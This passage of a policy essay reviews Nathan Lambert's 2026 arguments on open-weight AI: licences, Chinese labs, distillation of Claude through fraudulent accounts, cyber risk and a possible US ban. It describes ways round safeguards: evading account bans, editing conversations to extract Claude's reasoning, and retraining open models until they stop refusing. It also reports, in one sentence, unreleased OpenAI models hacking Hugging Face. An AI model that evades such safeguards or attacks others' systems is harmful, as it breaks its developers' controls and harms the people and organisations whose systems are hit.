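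Most people who download Kimi K3 will never reach those limits, which matter more to companies that would host it for others. Few people can run the model themselves, because its 2.8 trillion parameters need a server full of the latest Nvidia chips. By comparison, DeepSeek uses the MIT licence and Qwen the Apache 2.0 licence, which both let anyone use, change and sell the model as long as they keep the licence notice.

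In his Harvard slides, Lambert lists similar revenue limits for MiniMax M3 and Meta's Muse Spark Open. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, but GLM-5.3 requires a security review for companies above $10 billion. Llama's licence includes an acceptable-use policy. The terms for the first three generations of Gemma let Google restrict use remotely, but Gemma 4 moved to Apache 2.0. Lambert notes that the naming requirements have mostly not lasted and that courts have not tested many of these conditions.

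Ergo comes with a revenue-sharing licence and an acceptable-use policy. Brand called the spread of such licences two steps backwards, and doubted that Amazon would earn enough from Ergo to justify the legal work for its customers. The ATOM Report counts open-weight models regardless of licence, so a rising count does not necessarily mean people have more freedom to use them.

### The visit to Chinese laboratories

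In spring 2026 Lambert and Brand went to China to meet the people who make these models. In *Notes from inside China's AI labs* on Interconnects, Lambert describes stopping at Alibaba's Beijing campus on the way from the airport and then visiting Zhipu, Moonshot, Tsinghua University, Meituan, Xiaomi and 01.ai within 36 hours.

He found that many core contributors were students who worked as full members of the model teams. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, offer no internships. He thinks that students adapt quickly because they have fewer fixed ideas about what should work, and that researchers in China are more willing to do unglamorous work to improve the final model. Interconnected (2026), a different newsletter with a similar name, also reports from a tour that spring that the "interns" were mostly PhD students who stayed for a year or two and had full access to data and computing power.

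Every lab wanted more Nvidia chips. People spoke well of Huawei's chips for running models, but Nvidia's remained the standard for training them. The Kimi team was shocked when Lambert joked that a researcher at OpenAI might have a few thousand high-end chips to work with.

Lambert heard mostly practical reasons for releasing weights. Companies get feedback from outside developers, win attention abroad and can keep specially tuned versions for their own products. Practical motives also explain why a delivery company like Meituan trains a general-purpose model. It expects to depend on the technology and wants to control it. Lambert saw no sign of a master plan. He often heard government help mentioned, but didn't learn enough to say how much difference it made. In July Xi Jinping publicly committed China to open-source AI, so national policy now supports the companies' practice.

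After visiting Chinese laboratories, Lambert wrote that they treated each other with respect and felt more like an ecosystem than "battling tribes". A reader who said they worked at one of the laboratories replied that the rivalry was real and that people probably did not want to show it to a visitor. Lambert also first attributed researchers' reluctance to discuss the social effects of AI to humility, but later changed the passage to say that they had grown up in a system that does not encourage such debates.

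The laboratories told Lambert that they bought little training data because the data on sale in China was poor. That did not hold up well either, as by July he was hearing of new Chinese data companies and of laboratories that wanted to buy. In Lambert and Brand, *Open models recap*, Brand said he would "put error bars" on what they had been told. The situation may simply have changed in three months.

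Other accounts of the trip do not solve the problem. White's *Eight Days in China* names Lambert and Brand as travelling companions, so it partly covers the same meetings. Interconnected does not identify which laboratory its observations came from. The visit is good evidence of who does the work and how they explain it, but not of how many chips a company has or what it spends.

### The ATOM Project and the American response

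Lambert openly wants the United States to lead in open models. His ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models) campaigns for investment in them. He launched it with a memo in August 2025, after strong Chinese releases that summer, and the ATOM Report grew out of the data he gathered to make the case. A large Chinese lead helps his argument, but the list of models he counts is public, so others can check it. His testimony for Congress in September 2026 dealt with the balance of power in open models. That month Lambert (2026), in *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List*, shared the material he was using to write for policymakers.

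Nvidia was the campaign's strongest ally. It has a commercial reason to support open models, because a market with only a few large AI companies would leave it dependent on customers who can design their own chips. In early 2026 it released Nemotron 3 Super, which *Nvidia's Open Salvo, OpenAI's Amazon Deal, Grok Cuts Video Prices* called the first leading open-weight model from the United States since Llama 4.

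On 12 November Nvidia announced that Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive and that the finance chief, Colette Kress, would replace him in the interim. Two days later Lambert wrote that Huang had been "flooding the zone with funding" for open models and that the money would very likely dry up. By early December there was no sign of that, and Nvidia had announced Nemotron 4 Super for the first quarter of 2027. But Nvidia would have planned that model mostly under Huang, so its release will not show what his successor intends.

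Other American companies had become more active. Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, in July and Inkling 2 Small in November, which Lambert called the best Western open-weight model in a while, though far behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open. Its Llama models had fallen from 37% of open-model use on OpenRouter in January 2025 to zero by August. Amazon's Ergo surprised Lambert and Brand because the company had closed its AGI laboratory in July. Lambert had guessed that month that an American company would join the leading group of open developers by late November, most likely Nvidia, Thinking Machines or Reflection AI. He was close on the date but had not named Amazon.

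More money may not be enough to close the gap. In his essay on Huang's resignation, Lambert quotes Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, on why nobody in the United States had spent a few billion dollars to beat Kimi or DeepSeek: "It's not money, it's talent". Patel argues that most of the best researchers work at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and that the rest are spread across a hundred start-ups. He thinks Moonshot's staff are probably as skilled as those at the leading American laboratories and lack only computing power. Google, Meta and xAI have all at times fallen behind Chinese laboratories despite spending more.

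Lambert agrees completely, which is awkward for a campaign that asks for investment. He answers that talented people follow whoever is leading a movement, and that Huang helped to attract them. Money could still matter if it paid for an institution that good researchers wanted to join. He had also suggested on X in July that Chinese laboratories get more out of each dollar. A Kimi engineer replied that it helps to be catching up instead of trying to push the frontier. Catching up is cheaper in any country.

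Ergo is a small piece of evidence against Patel's view, because Amazon built it in a year when it was shutting its main AI laboratory and laying people off. So far, the case for Ergo is based on benchmark scores, and Lambert expects open models to look better on benchmarks than on other measures. Developers have only just begun to use Ergo.

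## Posts that predict and argue: distillation, cyber risk and limits on open models

Chinese developers may keep up on smaller budgets partly by training on the outputs of American models. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three of them of doing this, and Lambert responded on X the next day. He has since argued, mostly in his newsletter, about how much danger open-weight models pose to computer security and whether the United States will restrict them. These arguments depend more on his judgement than his download counts do, but some of his forecasts are specific enough to test.

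### Distillation

Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, is common and often legitimate. Lambert's own team had GPT-4o write many of the problems for Tülu 3. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic objects to distillation that is concealed and done on a large scale. It says DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax held over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, who spread the requests over many accounts and replaced each one that Anthropic banned.

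In his post of 24 February, Lambert called DeepSeek's share a rounding error and MiniMax's substantial. Anthropic's figures support him, with about 150,000 exchanges for DeepSeek (1% of the total), 3.4 million for Moonshot and 13 million for MiniMax. But DeepSeek's exchanges still amount to about a sixth of the prompts that Tülu 3 used for supervised fine-tuning, and five times those it used for RLVR. An exchange is not the same as a training example, and DeepSeek trains much larger models, but "rounding error" seems too dismissive because that much data can still be useful.

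Lambert also argued that distillation matters less as reinforcement learning takes over post-training. There is good reason to think so, since in reinforcement learning the model in training writes its own answers instead of imitating a stronger model's. But reinforcement learning still needs problems and a reward, and Anthropic says distillers used Claude for both. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used Claude as a reward model by having it grade answers against a rubric, and distillers also use it to generate the tens of thousands of tasks that a reinforcement learning run needs.

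They also want Claude's reasoning, the text it writes before it answers. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a report by 许 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes Anthropic's test of how much training on this reasoning helps. A model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, compared with 71.8% when trained on summaries of the reasoning. That is a large difference in coding, where answers are easy to check and reinforcement learning works well. The test doesn't measure how much a laboratory with its own strong reinforcement learning programme would gain from either the full reasoning or the summaries.

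Larger campaigns came to light after Lambert's post. Anthropic told US lawmakers, in a letter described by Lawfare, that operators affiliated with Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That averages about 640,000 a day, four times DeepSeek's entire total. Just Security concludes from the February disclosures that China's gains in efficiency "did not rest on engineering alone", the opposite of Lambert's conclusion. But Lambert accepted in April that distillation helps open models to some extent on benchmarks, so the dispute is about how much it helps.

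By July he was more concerned with Anthropic's motives. In *6 months to live for open models* (Lambert, 2026), an essay on Interconnects, he calls the campaign against distillation regulatory capture, the use of regulation to protect a company's own business. Anthropic would gain if the United States banned the Chinese developers it accused, and it had published little technical evidence. He adds that if Anthropic's models are as powerful as it says, it should be able to secure its own API. He wants laboratories to deal with distillation themselves.

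Three months later Anthropic did much of that. New accounts can no longer edit earlier parts of a conversation, which distillers had done to get at the reasoning. Classifiers block disguised requests for it, and customers who keep trying face tighter limits and pay for the blocked requests. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests that distillers now harvest 90 to 99% less data. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that the figure refers to reasoning tokens. 许 reports that Anthropic also gave up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid use.

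This supports Lambert's view that companies can do a lot without a ban. It is harder to reconcile with his description of Anthropic's campaign as mainly a bid for government protection, because Anthropic paid for these defences itself. The figures are Anthropic's own, though, and distillers can switch to less protected models. OpenAI published a post on the subject on 20 November, and Lambert and Brand link to it from their December podcast.

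If distillation explains much of China's progress and the defences against it work, Chinese models trained after October should start to fall further behind. Lambert expects the next GLM and Kimi models to make large gains around the turn of the year. Those models will be only a rough test of this, because their developers may still have data they collected earlier.

### Cyber risk and Claude Mythos

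In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software. That week, in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Lambert disagreed with the many people who had concluded that an open-weight model with the same ability would be very dangerous. He recalled similar fears about GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and argued that an attacker would need not only the weights but also software that lets the model use tools, and the computing power to run it. He guessed that a model with 8 trillion parameters would need around 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at roughly $10,000 a day.

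That price would put off a teenager but not a government or a successful criminal gang, and Lambert accepted that the best attackers would get better tools. He was unsure mainly because he did not know how much specialist knowledge had gone into training Mythos, or how much important software people could repair during months of private access to it. He also conceded that cyber abuse might be a "red line" beyond which releasing weights became morally grey. Open models usually take 6 to 18 months to reproduce a closed laboratory's abilities, and he called that delay a blessing.

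This time the delay was shorter. In an essay that autumn, Lambert wrote that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 had crossed the Mythos threshold and that its weights had been public for over a month, which puts their release less than six months after Anthropic's announcement. He saw little public evidence that much had changed. He wrote that even if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos itself, the world would have been "more or less fine". There would have been more incidents, but he thought the result would have looked like existing trends speeding up.

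His inference from GLM-5.3 to Mythos has a gap, because defenders had months to use Mythos to find and repair flaws before GLM-5.3 came out. They would not have had that head start if the Mythos weights had leaked in April, so a quiet September is weak evidence of what such a leak would have done.

In the same essay, Lambert wrote that people who feared open weights had in effect made a falsifiable prediction that current open-weight models would cripple cyber infrastructure and so cause substantial harm of a kind not seen before from AI. He expected them to be wrong. But Lambert worded this prediction for them, and he did not set a deadline or say how much damage would count. Investigators may also be unable to tell which model an attacker used, so even a serious attack might not show whether the prediction was right.

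A run of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which people called "Black October". Lambert discussed it with Brand in *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026) and linked to a thread with the policy writer Dean Ball about whether the frontier laboratories had raised a false alarm. On 30 October he revisited his own claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). Critics had told him that nobody predicted a true disaster, so he went back to what people had said in April.

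Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, had said that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states "would be an actual disaster". Anthropic had written that when such capabilities spread, the fallout "could be severe" for economies, public safety and national security. Lambert considers both claims exaggerated. He finds Zvi Mowshowitz more reasonable, though Mowshowitz had expected Mythos to give attackers unknown flaws in nearly all software and wrote, "It would be chaos." Of the three, only Wiblin comes close to the prediction Lambert set out to test, but his warning was about Mythos itself rather than the next open model.

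Lambert still largely stood by his essay but was "nervous about it", and reminded readers that he is not a cybersecurity expert. He conceded that "fine" was probably the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry manages software. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a new era of instability. He revised his argument to say that open models help defenders as well as attackers, and that companies will probably adopt them faster than attackers, most of whom have fewer resources. He guessed that most of the new flaws had been found with closed models, but with "very high error bars".

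Hugging Face is one good example of a defender benefiting from open models. After models that OpenAI was still developing hacked it, Hugging Face defended itself with an open model because closed models restricted the cyber work it needed to do. Lambert describes this in *Lessons from the hacks* (Lambert, 2026), where he calls the cyber risks of frontier AI "real and coming".

Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a working attack on a popular web browser. Lambert pointed out that a victim would still have to visit a malicious page, so finding the flaw was only one of several steps. That is true, but criminals have decades of experience luring people to such pages.

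Much of the misuse documented so far involves closed models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a hacktivist, several criminals and a state espionage operator who each used Claude to attack many victims, in operations that a year earlier would have taken teams of skilled people. None of the cyber cases involved Mythos. These cases fit Lambert's argument that keeping a model behind an API does not make it safe. However, Anthropic can only report on what happens on its own service, where it was also able to shut these operations down. Nobody can monitor people running GLM-5.3 on their own machines in the same way.

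Lambert's reading of events at the end of October was mixed. The people who respond to cyberattacks were strained, which he took as a sign that the system was working. He wrote in *Interconnects* (2026) that America's adversaries had probably used AI models and the new flaws to extract information secretly and on a large scale, but that it was not clear anyone would use these models at full force against public institutions. Such extraction would fit the acceleration he had described, but he was supposing that it had happened.

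On 14 November Lambert wrote that there had still been no major hack driven by a popular Chinese open-weight model. If he was right, the prediction he attributed to his opponents had not come true. But he no longer sounded confident that this would last, and called such a hack "a matter of when, not if".

### The forecast of a ban

Lambert worries about such a hack partly for political reasons. On the 2 December podcast, he said that a single cyberattack using a Chinese open-weight model could lead the United States to cut off access to all of them. He had been expecting restrictions since June, when the government barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced models. That month he and Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, argued against a ban in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (Lambert and Xu, 2026). They wrote it as an op-ed for a general audience, but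 every outlet they approached turned it down.

On 12 July, Lambert forecast that the most likely action was a ban or indefinite delay on any open-weight model "meaningfully above" the range of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2, and that this should happen within six months, by about 12 January 2027. He had heard that the White House was discussing an executive order, but thought it would probably cover only Chinese models and use by the government. An order that narrow would not fulfil the forecast as he worded it.

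By 5 December the United States had not imposed the restriction. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo are both above the level he named, by the measures he uses, and Americans can download both. The new US rule discussed on the December podcast covers remote access to chips. It may slow Chinese developers, but it does not stop anyone from publishing or downloading weights. The forecast looks likely to fail, because Congress is unlikely to pass a law in the five weeks that remain, which leaves only a sudden executive order, perhaps after an attack.

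Lambert suggested in July that an American company could relieve the pressure by releasing an equally capable open model. Ergo comes close to that. By November, his most immediate worry was careless regulation by individual states, followed by national rules.

The case for limits starts from the fact that nobody can recall weights after release. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control at that point, so export controls work only if they act at the right places. A company that runs a closed model can ban an account, fix a safeguard or withdraw the model, but anyone can retrain or edit an open-weight model until it stops refusing harmful requests. By October, some companies were selling access to open models altered this way, a practice Lambert and Brand discussed on their podcast.

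*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* applies the same point to the defences that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed, nearly all of which assume that bad actors do not have the weights. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that a bill cannot deal with catastrophic risks if it lets anyone publish any model they like as long as it is open.

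Lambert's main reply is that an American ban would keep the models from law-abiding American companies and researchers, but not from criminals unless China banned the same models. He thinks that only a global agreement could put a ceiling on open models and that the world is not close to one. A ban would also concentrate power in a few companies and give another country the lead in open models. In his November essay, he argues that these effects would be far harder to undo than the ban would be to pass.

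He also worries about safety research. Outsiders cannot repeat large-scale reinforcement learning or test how alignment training works without a model they can modify, and open models only a few months behind the frontier let them study systems close to the most advanced ones. This is probably his best argument, and his own career supports it. It supports giving the weights to researchers more strongly than giving them to everyone, but under a system of approved access somebody, perhaps a competitor, would have to decide who counts as a researcher.

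His argument that bans only delay the inevitable is weaker. In April he called a delay of 6 to 18 months a blessing. In August he argued that a ban would weaken the motive to prepare, which, if true, would reconcile the two positions. But Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos was also a delay, and defenders used it to look for flaws. A longer delay would help only if they kept using the time.

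Artzi (2026) complains in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that self-interest on all sides keeps this debate shallow. Yoav Artzi, a professor at Cornell, discloses that he also works for Google DeepMind. He notes that open models threaten the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic, that Nvidia benefits from having many smaller customers, and that academics, himself included, depend on open models for their research. Lambert also has an interest, since he is a paid adviser to an open-model company and runs a non-profit for open research, so there is as much reason to check his claims about a ban as Anthropic's claims about distillation.

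Artzi takes the safety concerns seriously. A determined person can get around the safeguards on a closed model, but he compares an open model to a pistol left on the table and a closed one to a pistol locked in a cabinet. Lambert emphasises that an open model helped with the defence in the Hugging Face incident. Artzi notes that Hugging Face also knew whose model had broken in and could hold OpenAI responsible. It would have had nobody to turn to if a stranger had been running downloaded weights.

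Artzi thinks both camps neglect the question of who pays for open models. Volunteers can write open-source software in their own time, but training a model takes expensive chips and electricity. If the accusations of distillation are true, open models also depend on spending by the closed laboratories. Chinese state support might cover the costs, though outsiders can't tell how much of it the laboratories receive. Artzi suspects that China's industrial policy may decide the outcome, whatever the merits of the arguments. If he is right, laboratories will keep releasing open-weight models whether or not the United States restricts them.
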